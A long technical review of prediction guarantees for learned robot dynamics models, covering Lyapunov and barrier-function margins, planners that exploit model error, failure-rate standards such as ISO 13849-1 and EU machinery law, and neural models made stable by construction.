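# Prediction guarantees for learned dynamics models in safety-critical robotics

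## What a learned dynamics model is and what can be guaranteed about it

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts how a physical system will move, given its current state and motor commands. Robots use such models to plan motions and to choose commands many times a second. When a wrong command could injure a person or wreck the machine, good average accuracy on past data offers little assurance, because the model may still fail in a particular state. Researchers in machine learning and control theory therefore try to prove properties of these models and of the robots that use them. These proofs differ considerably in what they cover, and the differences are easy to miss.

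### One joint and its model

A robot elbow driven by an electric motor has a state, a control input and dynamics. The state is the set of numbers that determine what happens next, here the joint's angle and angular velocity. The control input is the torque the motor applies. The dynamics are the rule that turns state and input into motion, usually written ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the input and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the discrete version, in which f gives the state one time step later. A controller, or policy, is a function π that takes the state and returns an input, u = π(x). The joint and controller together form a closed loop, whose motion ẋ = f(x, π(x)) depends only on the state.

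Much of f is textbook mechanics. The motor works against inertia, gravity and friction, and the first two can be calculated from masses and lengths. Friction is harder to model. The usual formula adds a constant offset, a viscous term proportional to speed and a Coulomb term that changes sign with the direction of motion. *The Dynamic Model of the UR10 Robot and its ROS2 Integration* (2025) gives this formula and then replaces it with a smoother curve, because real friction deviates from it, especially when the joint reverses. In joints with harmonic drives, a compact type of gear, friction also depends strongly on temperature, as *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes. In the robot arm of *Newtonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2025), friction made up a notable part of the torque that the motors had to supply.

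Other machines are harder to model. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) models a joint with two opposing artificial muscles, where friction grows with the total tension in the tendons. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) cites soft robots and flapping-wing aircraft, which fly on unsteady airflow, as systems whose equations are hard to obtain or use. Even a well-understood arm has uncertain dynamics once it picks something up, because the load's mass distribution may be unknown (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, 2021).

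So engineers measure the system and fit a model f̂, often by keeping the known physics and learning only a correction to it. The true dynamics are then the model plus an error:

f(x, u) = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u).

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) starts from this equation. The equation assumes nothing, because it defines ε as whatever the model gets wrong. ε depends on the input as well as the state, so a model can be accurate under gentle commands and inaccurate under violent ones. It is also an error in the rate of change at one instant, so a separate calculation is needed to find how far the predicted position has drifted after, say, ten seconds. Researchers often express that drift as a tube around the planned motion.

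### Three different guarantees

A model-stability guarantee concerns only the model f̂ and ensures that every motion f̂ generates converges to a target state. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, built neural networks with this property from every starting state. Their proof holds even for an untrained network with random weights. This is a strength of the construction, but it also shows that the guarantee has little to do with any particular robot, since an untrained network doesn't describe one. Manek and Kolter call their setting simpler than finding a stabilising controller for known dynamics, because dynamics that are entirely learned can be forced to be stable.

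An error-bound guarantee limits how much the model can differ from the real system. It has the form ‖ε(x, u)‖ ≤ r for all states x and inputs u in a stated region, sometimes only with a stated probability. Gaussian processes and conformal prediction are two ways to obtain r.

A closed-loop guarantee is about how the real robot behaves under its controller, for example that the joint reaches its target or never enters a forbidden set of states. This is the guarantee that matters to a person standing next to the robot. It too may hold with certainty or only with some probability. Brunke and colleagues distinguish both kinds from methods that only encourage safety by penalising violations during training.

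Stability of the model does not guarantee stability of the real closed-loop system, as an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues shows. Their model is ẋ = u, but the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so near zero it responds to every command in the direction opposite to the model's prediction. Under the controller u = −2x, the model becomes ẋ = −2x and converges to zero from any start. The real system becomes ẋ = 2x(1 + x) and moves away from zero from any nonzero start close to it.

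The same problem arises in a less contrived form on real robots. Pathak and colleagues study robots that learn a motion from demonstrations, using a model that maps each position to a desired velocity. Many such methods produce a provably stable motion plan but assume a "perfect executor", a low-level controller that follows the plan exactly. Delays, disturbances and unmodelled dynamics make the actual robot deviate from the plan. Pathak and colleagues add a stabilising controller and an adaptive one, which estimates the mismatch and compensates for it. They prove that the robot stays within a set distance of the plan if the mismatch and its slope are bounded. In simulations on the LASA handwriting dataset, these controllers reduced the deviation to between 12 and 24 per cent of its value with the learned plan alone, depending on the disturbance.

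An error bound is not sufficient alone either. A perfect model of a pendulum standing upright has r = 0, and the pendulum still falls over if the controller applies no torque. The bound provides the number that a suitable controller needs. It also has to hold, and the error has to be small, over all the states that the control loop can visit. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) points out that, for learned feedback controllers, a small error on the training samples is in general not enough, because the loop generates its own states and feeds the errors back into them.

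### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

To prove that a system converges without solving its equations, engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is a function V with V(0) = 0 at the target, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0

at every state other than the target. Here ∇V is the gradient, the direction in which V rises most steeply. The picture is a bowl with the target at the bottom. The contour lines of V are closed loops around the target, and the inequality means that the motion crosses every contour inwards. V often resembles the energy of a damped system, but it need not be a physical quantity. A stronger inequality, dV/dt ≤ −cV with c > 0, also gives a speed: V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct).

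Often the inequality holds only near the target. For ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², the rate is dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative only while |x| < 1. Starts inside that interval converge to zero and starts beyond it run off to infinity. The set of starting states that converge is the region of attraction. For most systems nobody can compute it exactly, so proofs settle for a part of it, a set of the form

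V(x) ≤ V_max

on which V falls everywhere except at the target. In the picture, this is the bowl filled with water up to a level V_max: a motion that starts under water can only go deeper. The shape of the set matters. V might fall throughout some rectangle of states, and a motion could still slide out through one side of it, into territory where the inequality fails. It cannot leave through a contour of V. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, treat the size of the region of attraction as a measure of robustness in its own right, since a larger region leaves more room for a disturbance.

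Convergence says nothing about what the joint hits on the way. For that there are barrier functions. A barrier function h is positive or zero on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and the controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −γh(x), with γ > 0.

Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so on the boundary h may not fall at all. For example, suppose the joint's drive accepts velocity commands and h is the remaining angle before a mechanical stop. With γ = 2 per second, the joint may approach the stop at up to 1 radian per second when it is 0.5 radians away, and at up to 0.2 radians per second when it is 0.1 radians away.

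Schoellig and colleagues stress that some states satisfy every constraint and yet make a later violation unavoidable, such as a heavy arm already moving fast towards the stop. Checking only that the joint is clear of the stop now is therefore not enough. A valid barrier function must exclude those states too, so the safe set it defines is often smaller than the set of states that satisfy the constraints. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system is generally difficult.

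### The margin

All these inequalities contain f, which nobody knows. The controller has only f̂. Substituting the sum f̂ + ε gives

dV/dt = ∇V · f̂ + ∇V · ε.

The last term is unknown, but it cannot exceed ‖∇V‖ times ‖ε‖, a value it reaches when the error points straight up the side of the bowl. If the error is at most r, the term is at most ‖∇V‖r. The controller can therefore demand more of the model than it needs from the robot:

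∇V · f̂ + cV ≤ −‖∇V‖r.

The extra fall ‖∇V‖r is a margin that keeps V falling on the real system at a rate of at least cV for any error within its bound. The margin is large where V is steep, because a given error in velocity changes V fastest there. For a barrier function, the same argument gives ∇h · f̂ + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖r. With r = 0.5 radians per second, the joint near its mechanical stop may now approach the stop at no more than 2h − 0.5 radians per second. The commanded speed therefore reaches zero a quarter of a radian before the stop, and the joint loses that part of its range because the model is imperfect.

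The price takes another form when the goal is convergence. Let x be the joint's angle from its target, let V = x², and suppose that the model under control is ẋ = −2x, with an error of at most r = 0.5. The gradient of V is 2x, so on the model V changes at the rate 2x · (−2x) = −4x². The error can add at most |2x| · 0.5 = |x|. On the real joint, then,

dV/dt ≤ −4x² + |x| = −|x|(4|x| − 1),

which is certain to be negative only where |x| exceeds 0.25. From further out the joint moves inwards; closer in, the proof is silent. A joint that starts 1 radian away is within 0.27 radians after two seconds, and in the long run the joint settles within 0.25 radians of the target, about 14 degrees, with no assurance that it reaches the target itself. Nor is the figure pessimistic. If the error happens to be a constant +0.5, the real joint obeys ẋ = −2x + 0.5 and comes to rest at exactly 0.25.

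The calculation also depends on where the bound holds. If engineers have established r = 0.5 for all |x| ≤ 1, the argument covers every start in that interval, because V falls at the interval's edges and the joint cannot leave. If they have established it only for |x| ≤ 0.2, the argument does not guarantee that the joint stays in the interval from any start.

A stiffer controller shrinks the leftover interval. Under ẋ = −10x the same r leaves 0.05 radians, provided that r still applies when the commands are five times as large. Removing the interval altogether would require the margin to hold right up to the target. The modelled velocity would then have to jump from +0.5 or more just left of the target to −0.5 or less just right of it, which no continuous controller can produce. The stability theorem of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues concludes that the state converges to the target itself,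 but it assumes both a continuous controller and the full margin at every state around the target. These two assumptions conflict when r is above zero and the model is continuous. In practice, one can use convergence to a neighbourhood of the target. Schoellig and colleagues state this in general form as input-to-state stability, in which the distance from the target is at most a term that decays over time plus a term that grows with the largest disturbance. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) proves a similar result for a neural-network controller, where bounded modelling errors lead to bounded tracking errors.

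Exact convergence is recovered if the error shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target. If the error bound in the example is |ε| ≤ |x| instead of the constant 0.5, dV/dt is at most −4x² + 2x² = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at zero. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) uses a condition of this type, which allows the closed loop to differ from a reference system that is stable by construction, as long as the difference stays below a state-dependent limit. A separate local argument covers a small ball around the target.

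Margins make a difference in experiments. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues controlled a simulated inverted pendulum using a learned cubic model. The controller stabilised the pendulum with a margin of r = 0.53 but not with r = 0.

Their other example shows how an error bound measured under one controller can fail under another. It uses the pair of systems from earlier, with model ẋ = u and truth ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and the safe states are x ≥ 0. A first controller applies a constant u = −0.3, which increases x on the real system and so keeps it safe. Over two seconds, the model error stays below about 1.34 in nine out of ten motions. An engineer then uses r = 1.34 as the margin in a barrier condition with γ = 0.5, which requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. Near the boundary, the model predicts that this input pushes x strongly away from it, but the real system moves strongly towards it. At the boundary the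 error is twice the input, about 2.7, which is double the assumed bound. Every motion that was safe under the old controller leaves the safe set under the new one.

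## Setting the requirement: which failures, and how rarely

A new controller can carry a robot into states where its model is badly wrong, and with a planner this happens systematically. A planner searches for a sequence of inputs with a good predicted outcome, and a prediction can look good either because the sequence works or because the model's error makes it look better than it is. Suppose that 300 candidate plans would each score exactly 10 on the real robot, where lower is better, and that the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The plan with the best predicted score will appear to score about 7.1, because the search picks out the largest favourable error even though the model is right on average.

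### Plans that exploit model error

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in world models, learned dynamics models that predict a compressed description of future camera images. In one simulated task, Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones close to those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues ran the planner on 148 problems and executed the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Between rounds 11 and 30, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. At round 30, the plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that the search had solved in at least one round.

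They traced the problem to the training data, in which the stored positions recorded only half of each movement. The model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's average error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39 to 82 per cent. Restricting the planner to the range of actions in the training data raised it only to 52 per cent.

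Wall is an extreme case. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. Replanning also helps. The planner solved 88 per cent of the Wall problems when it stopped after ten rounds and could make a second plan from where the first ended, but replanning is less useful to a robot whose first plan ends in a collision.

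Other experiments also gave mixed results. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a simulated swing-up task, and suggests they are likely due to the short planning horizon and replanning at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners' predictions were too optimistic by a similar amount, and there was no evidence that the main gradient-based method exploited the model more than random sampling did. But *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm whose model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better search cannot correct that error, but retraining on the planner's own failures raised success on the harder problems from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with that model, and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent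 with another.

A theoretical result suggests that the problem won't disappear entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another under the model but below it under the true dynamics. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies and under mild conditions, essentially every model that doesn't order all the policies correctly is exploitable. The theorem doesn't establish that the reversal substantially reduces performance or that a planner will find it, so it is compatible with the small effects in some experiments. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a relaxed form of exploitation.

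An average is a poor error bound for prediction guarantees. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, planned motions for a simulated car, quadrotor and rope, and computed a tube around each plan from an assumed bound on the model error. With the average training error as the bound, the real motion left its tube in 6 of 50 car trials, 14 of 65 quadrotor trials and all 10 rope trials. With the largest training error, the car never left its tube, but the tubes were so wide that the planner found no plan for 19 of the 50 car problems or for any of the quadrotor problems. This bound was still too small for the rope, which left its tube in 6 of 10 trials. With a third bound, which grows with distance from the training data, the real motion never left its tube when the planner also had to keep the whole tube close to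 those data. Without that restriction, it left the tube in 43 of 50 car trials, all 65 quadrotor trials and 9 of 10 rope trials.

### The four parts of a requirement

Engineers need to decide what a bound must guarantee before they choose one. A usable requirement specifies a forbidden event, an operating region, a duration and a tolerated rate. For the elbow joint, it might read: with a load of at most 2 kilograms and a motor temperature between 10 and 50 °C, the joint may touch its mechanical stop in at most one in a million ten-second motions.

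Brunke and colleagues write the event as a constraint function c that is at most zero when the robot is safe. For the joint, c could be minus the remaining angle before the stop. A hard constraint is c_k ≤ 0 at every time step k from 0 to N. The probabilistic version is

Pr(c_k ≤ 0) ≥ p for every k.

This condition applies to each step separately. A controller that issues 100 commands a second takes 1,000 steps in a ten-second motion, so p = 0.95 permits an average of 50 unsafe steps per motion. A stronger requirement covers the whole motion: Pr(c_k ≤ 0 for all k) ≥ 0.95. An engineer can meet it without assuming that the steps are independent by requiring p = 0.99995 at each step, which keeps the sum of the 1,000 failure probabilities to at most 0.05.

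Brunke and colleagues also describe a limit on the expected sum of c over the motion. This limit can be weaker still, because if c measures signed distance, a long stretch with plenty of clearance can offset a collision.

Sometimes an event is dangerous only if it lasts. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) shows how to express this in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In its example, whenever an oven's temperature exceeds 400 °F, it must fall below that value within one second and stay below it for at least ten seconds. A similar rule could apply to a robot's contact force. Some versions of the logic also give a number for how close the system came to breaking the rule, which a designer can use to choose a controller with a larger safety margin.

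The operating region has to cover everything that affects the model error, including the commands. Otherwise a planner can satisfy the written requirement and still leave the conditions in which the error was measured.

### Rates and duties in force

The most widely used failure rates for machine control systems come from ISO 13849-1, which covers safety functions such as stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. The standard grades these functions into five performance levels by PFH, which the 2023 edition defines as the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, according to DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). IDEC, a manufacturer of safety equipment, puts the chance of a dangerous failure at level a, the least demanding, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 for an hour of operation.

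| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years |

The standard covers software design but does not specify which level a particular application needs (ISO, 2023). For industrial robots, ISO 10218 specifies the level. Its 2011 edition made level d the default for a robot's safety-related control parts. The 2025 edition has more explicit functional-safety requirements, which also depend on the class of robot.

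These levels apply to a safety function whatever technology performs it, but they fit learned components badly. A PFH calculation covers random hardware failures. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) added a more flexible method of calculation using Markov models, in which a system moves between working and failed states at given rates. But a neural network, which doesn't wear out, makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often the robot encounters inputs that cause errors. ISO 13849-1 handles software faults through rules for development and testing, and gives no method for converting a model-error bound into a PFH.

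European machinery law imposes duties on manufacturers but sets no numerical failure rate. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design control systems so that faults and errors in the logic do not lead to hazardous situations. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. Manufacturers must also prevent changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if those changes could create a hazard. This matters for any dynamics model that keeps updating in service.

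When machine learning performs the safety function itself, an outside body must also assess the component, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. Industry associations asked to delay this requirement by at least 24 months, but the trade-union confederation ETUC opposed the delay. It is unclear whether the "self-evolving" category covers a network that stops learning before sale, because the Regulation's list of definitions does not include the term. A learned model that only plans motions, with a separate conventional system to stop the robot, seems to fall outside the category.

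An amendment of July 2026 kept the 2027 date. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that, under the amendment, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will be only in the Machinery Regulation, to avoid overlap with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They must reflect the AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy but set no hourly failure rate.

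Civil aviation has the strictest limit, with European and US certification guidance for large passenger aeroplanes allowing each catastrophic failure condition an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. As with machinery, the number doesn't apply directly to software. Certification instead requires a more rigorous software development process when the possible consequences of failure are worse. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but it doesn't change the failure target.

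### From one motion to one hour

Papers on learned dynamics often state a guarantee for a single motion, commonly at 90 or 95 per cent. If each motion lasts T seconds and violates its bound with probability at most δ, then a robot that moves continuously has an expected number of violations per hour of at most

δ × 3600 / T.

A 95 per cent guarantee on ten-second motions (δ = 0.05) allows up to 18 violations an hour on average, since there are 360 motions in an hour. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, which is 18 million to 180 million times lower. A 99.9 per cent guarantee still allows 0.36 violations an hour. To reach 10⁻⁶ an hour, δ would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, far smaller than realistic calibration sets or robot trials can establish.

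The average of 18 doesn't depend on whether the violations are independent, but their pattern does. If they are independent, the chance of an hour with no violation is about one in 100 million. Otherwise, one robot in twenty might have a violation on every motion while the other nineteen have none. In some guarantees, 95 per cent is instead the probability that a bound fitted to one dataset holds everywhere. The remaining 5 per cent is then the chance that the bound fails somewhere, so multiplying it by 360 motions doesn't give the expected number of violations.

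Even where the multiplication is valid, the result is not an accident rate. δ is an upper bound on how often violations occur, and the real frequency may be much lower. A violation may mean only that the arm moved a centimetre outside its tube, with nobody nearby. A PFH, by contrast, is the rate of failures that leave a safety function unable to work. Real robots also have other safeguards, such as force limits, light curtains and backup controllers.

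The gap does show how reliable those safeguards must be. Suppose that one violation in a hundred would injure someone without them. The 95 per cent guarantee then permits 0.18 of these dangerous violations an hour. To keep injuries to 10⁻⁶ an hour, the safeguards could miss no more than about one dangerous violation in 180,000. If a safeguard breaks without anyone noticing, the next dangerous violation could come after five and a half hours on average. Over months of operation, the injury rate would then be close to the rate at which the safeguard breaks, and improving the model's guarantee from 95 to 99 per cent would barely change it.

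So a guarantee at this level can make a robot more useful, for example by reducing the number of emergency stops, but the safety case has to rest on another protection that is independent of the model. If a safety monitor calculates stopping distances with the same learned dynamics as the planner, the error that makes a plan dangerous can also make the monitor brake too late.

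## Building stability into the model

A learned model can predict that an arm will accelerate forever or come to rest halfway to its target. Engineers can rule out such predictions before training by choosing a family of stable models and fitting the data only within that family. However, if the real system does not belong to the family, no amount of data will produce an accurate model.

### Motions learned from demonstrations

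Much of the early work dealt with demonstrated motions like those that Pathak and colleagues study, where the model ẋ = f̂(x) gives a desired velocity at each position. A user guides the arm to a target several times, and a regression method fits f̂ to the recorded positions and velocities. If somebody pushes the arm aside, the robot evaluates f̂ at the new position and continues from there. Because f̂ describes how the arm should move, not how its mechanics respond to torque, the designer can choose to make it stable without assuming anything about the arm's physics.

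A dynamics model fitted by ordinary regression is reliable only near the demonstrations it was trained on. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, fitted several standard methods to three demonstrations of a two-dimensional movement. With an unconstrained mixture of Gaussians, motions that started near the demonstrations stopped just beside the target, and others stopped far from it or diverged. Locally weighted regression predicted zero velocity everywhere outside a boundary around the data, so an arm that crossed the boundary would stop. Gaussian process regression reached the target only from a narrow area around the demonstrations.

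Their own method keeps the mixture of Gaussians but constrains it. Each Gaussian covers part of the workspace and has a matrix A_k that defines a linear motion around the target x*. The model is a weighted average of these motions:

f̂(x) = Σ w_k(x) A_k (x − x*).

The weights w_k(x) are positive, add up to 1 and shift from one Gaussian to the next as the arm moves. With the Lyapunov function V = ‖x − x*‖²,

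dV/dt = 2 Σ w_k(x) (x − x*)ᵀ A_k (x − x*).

V falls everywhere except at the target if every matrix A_k satisfies zᵀA_k z < 0 for all nonzero z. Training optimizes the fit to the demonstrations under that constraint.

Making each linear motion converge by itself would not be enough. Suppose that the target is at zero and that one matrix gives the velocity (−x₁ + 10x₂, −x₂) while another gives (−x₁, 10x₁ − x₂). Both systems converge from every starting point. Where their weights are equal, however, the model's velocity is (−x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₁ − x₂). At the point (1, 1), this velocity is (4, 4), which points directly away from the target.

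Because V is the squared distance, the hand has to get closer to the target at every moment, so it can't first back away to go round an obstacle or write a letter with a loop, for example. Abyaneh and Lin (2023), in *Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems through Imitation*, identified this as the method's main weakness. They fitted a polynomial model together with a polynomial V, which allows more complicated paths, and tested the result on a real Kinova arm.

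### Correcting a neural network's predictions

Manek and Kolter use neural networks for both the dynamics and V. Their construction starts with a nominal network g(x), which may predict any velocity at all, and corrects its output so that the final model f̂ satisfies

∇V · f̂ ≤ −αV,

where α is a positive constant. At a given state x, ∇V and V are just numbers, so the condition is linear in the velocity. The permitted velocities fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to ∇V. If g(x) lies in the half-space, the model uses it unchanged. Otherwise the model uses the nearest permitted velocity, which lies on the boundary, straight across from g(x) in the direction of −∇V. So f̂ = g − s∇V for some number s. Putting this into ∇V · f̂ = −αV gives

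∇V · g − s‖∇V‖² = −αV, and hence s = (∇V · g + αV) / ‖∇V‖².

One formula covers both cases:

f̂ = g − ∇V · max(0, ∇V · g + αV) / ‖∇V‖².

Suppose that x = (1, 0), V = ‖x‖² and α = 1, and that the nominal network predicts the velocity g = (0.5, 1). Then V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0), so V would rise at the rate ∇V · g = 1 when it should fall at a rate of at least 1. Dividing the excess of 2 by ‖∇V‖² = 4 gives s = 0.5. Subtracting the correction 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0) from g gives the corrected prediction (−0.5, 1). The correction turns the outward motion inward but leaves the sideways motion unchanged, because sideways motion doesn't affect V.

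If V lies between κ‖x‖² and M‖x‖² for some positive constants κ and M, the exponential decay of V carries over to the distance from the target:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/κ) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2).

The distance may therefore grow at first, by a factor of up to √(M/κ), which the 2011 method didn't allow.

Because the correction is part of the model, the usual gradient methods can train both networks to reduce the prediction error. Training also reshapes V so that the correction changes accurate predictions less. Other methods add a penalty to the training loss whenever V rises at a training point, but this does not guarantee that V won't rise at other states.

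### Why V can have only one minimum

If V had a local minimum, local maximum or saddle point away from the target, ∇V would be zero there but V would be positive. The condition would then be 0 ≤ −αV, which no velocity satisfies. The formula would divide a positive number by zero at that point, and the correction would grow without limit as the state approached it.

Manek and Kolter avoid this by making V convex, like a single bowl. They use a network q(x) in which each layer combines the previous layer's outputs with positive weights, adds a linear function of x and applies a convex function that never decreases. Each of these operations preserves convexity. They then set

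V(x) = σ(q(x) − q(0)) + κ‖x‖²,

where κ is a small positive constant and σ is zero for negative numbers and curves smoothly upwards for positive ones. Subtracting q(0) makes V zero at the target. The quadratic term keeps V positive everywhere else, even where q is lower than at the target.

At the target, V and ∇V are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0. For a convex V with V(0) = 0, V is at most ‖∇V‖‖x‖, so the correction's length is at most ‖g(x)‖ + α‖x‖. If the nominal network satisfies g(0) = 0, the correction shrinks to zero as x approaches the target, and setting f̂(0) = 0 makes the model continuous there. Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano (2022), in *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*, require g(0) = 0 and note that the original theorem doesn't explicitly discuss this point. An engineer can meet the requirement by subtracting g(0) from all the nominal network's predictions.

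The model can behave oddly if the learned velocity g(x) is not zero at the target. In one dimension, with the target at x = 0, Lyapunov function V = x² and decay rate α = 1, suppose g(x) = 0.5 near the target. Just left of the target, this velocity moves the joint towards it, so the model keeps it. To the right, the correction replaces it with −x/2. The modelled joint therefore reaches the target from the left at 0.5 radians per second and stops instantly, which no real joint can do, even though the model is stable.

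Convexity also limits the motions that the model can represent. To loosen this limit, Manek and Kolter optionally pass x through an invertible function F before it enters q, which can bend the bowl's round contours into other shapes. The composed function has no second minimum, but adding κ‖x‖² in the original coordinates can create one where the slopes of the two terms cancel. Replacing that term with κ‖F(x) − F(0)‖² prevents this, provided that F and its inverse are both smooth.

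Other methods drop the convexity requirement on V and change the correction formula. *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs* (2024) adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the dynamics defined near a second minimum of V but doesn't prevent V from having one. The constant also makes the correction slightly too small in most places and much too small near a stationary point. The model is therefore no longer stable by construction, and users have to check the trained V.

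### Tests on pendulums and robot arms

Manek and Kolter tested their method on simulated, damped pendulums with up to eight links. Each link has an angle and an angular velocity, so the largest pendulum has 16 state variables. They trained the model on pairs of states and rates of change, then compared predicted and simulated motion over 999 time steps. An ordinary network's error kept growing, while the stable model's error grew at first but later declined.

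The late decline in error is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the simulated pendulum and the stable model both end up hanging at rest, however badly the model predicts the swings before that. A planner relies more on the early part of the motion, where both models' errors were growing. The stable model also can't represent the pendulum exactly. A pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there, but the model has to predict that it moves, because V must fall everywhere except at the hanging position.

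In *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (2023), Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues applied the same correction to demonstrated motions with up to 32 dimensions and ran learned motions on a physical Franka arm. They improved accuracy by adding a clock signal to the model. This probably helped because ẋ = f̂(x) allows only one velocity at each position, so its paths cannot cross to form a figure of eight. A clock removes that restriction, but it keeps running even if someone holds the arm still.

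### Adding control inputs

These models have no control input, so a planner can't use them to compare commands. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023) add one in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*. They train a controller π alongside the model and V, and require ∇V · f̂(x, u) ≤ −αV only for u = π(x). They reject requiring it for every u as too restrictive, since the robot would then have to approach its target whatever the motors did. The model calculates the correction for u = π(x) and applies the same shift to its predictions for all other inputs.

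Kashima and colleagues use a similar idea for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, where B is known. The learned model may be unstable without control, as long as the learned controller stabilises it. They tested this on the van der Pol oscillator, which circles the target when uncontrolled. The learned model reproduced the circling, and the learned controller brought both the model and the simulated oscillator to rest.

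This still doesn't prove that the controller works on the real system. Kashima and colleagues prove that it does if, on a region V(x) ≤ V_max, the model error is smaller than the rate at which V falls in the model divided by an upper bound on ‖∇V‖. This reverses the margin argument by using a given margin to determine the largest permitted error. In the oscillator test, the condition failed at 13 of 10,000 data points even though the controller worked. With other settings, the condition held at every data point, but the controller's commands became much larger.

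Kashima and colleagues conclude that the second controller is guaranteed to stabilise the true system. However, the theorem requires the condition to hold between the data points too, and the condition will almost always fail near the target. The permitted error there shrinks with the square of the distance to the target, but any mismatch in slope between the model and the true system produces an error that shrinks only in proportion to that distance. The check also used the true dynamics, which nobody has for a real robot.

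Min and colleagues extend their result beyond the data points by using Lipschitz constants. Let d be the largest distance from any state, with its controller's command, to the nearest training sample, and let e be the largest model error on the samples. The true system reaches a ball of radius r around the target if

(L + L̂)d + e < ακr² / G,

where L and L̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the true system and the model, and G is the largest value of ‖∇V‖ outside the ball.

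A rough calculation for their inverted pendulum shows how demanding this condition is. They drew 100,000 random samples from a region that extends to 4 in angle and angular velocity and to 5 in torque, so a typical point is about 0.1 from the nearest sample. Because the pendulum is light, one extra unit of torque changes its acceleration by 27 units, which makes Ld alone at least 2.7. Even with a perfect fit at every sample, the larger of their two values of α and the simplest possible V, the condition holds only for r above about 2.5. The controller brought the pendulum to its target in simulation, but the theorem explains little of that success.

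### Loops, changes of coordinates and energy

Some robots should settle into a repeated motion, such as walking or stirring. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) extends the correction from a point to a set, such as a closed loop. V is then zero on the whole set and positive elsewhere. A second correction removes any velocity that would carry the state off the set.

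The loop's shape is unknown in advance, so the model learns an invertible change of coordinates z = φ(x) in which the loop is a simple shape such as a circle. The final step must convert velocities back to the original coordinates, which requires the inverse of φ's matrix of derivatives. The paper's formula instead applies the inverse of φ itself, which is correct for a model that predicts the next state but not for one that predicts a rate of change. For example, if φ(x) = x + 1 and the model in the new coordinates is ż = −z, the state should settle at x = −1, but the printed formula makes it settle at x = −2.

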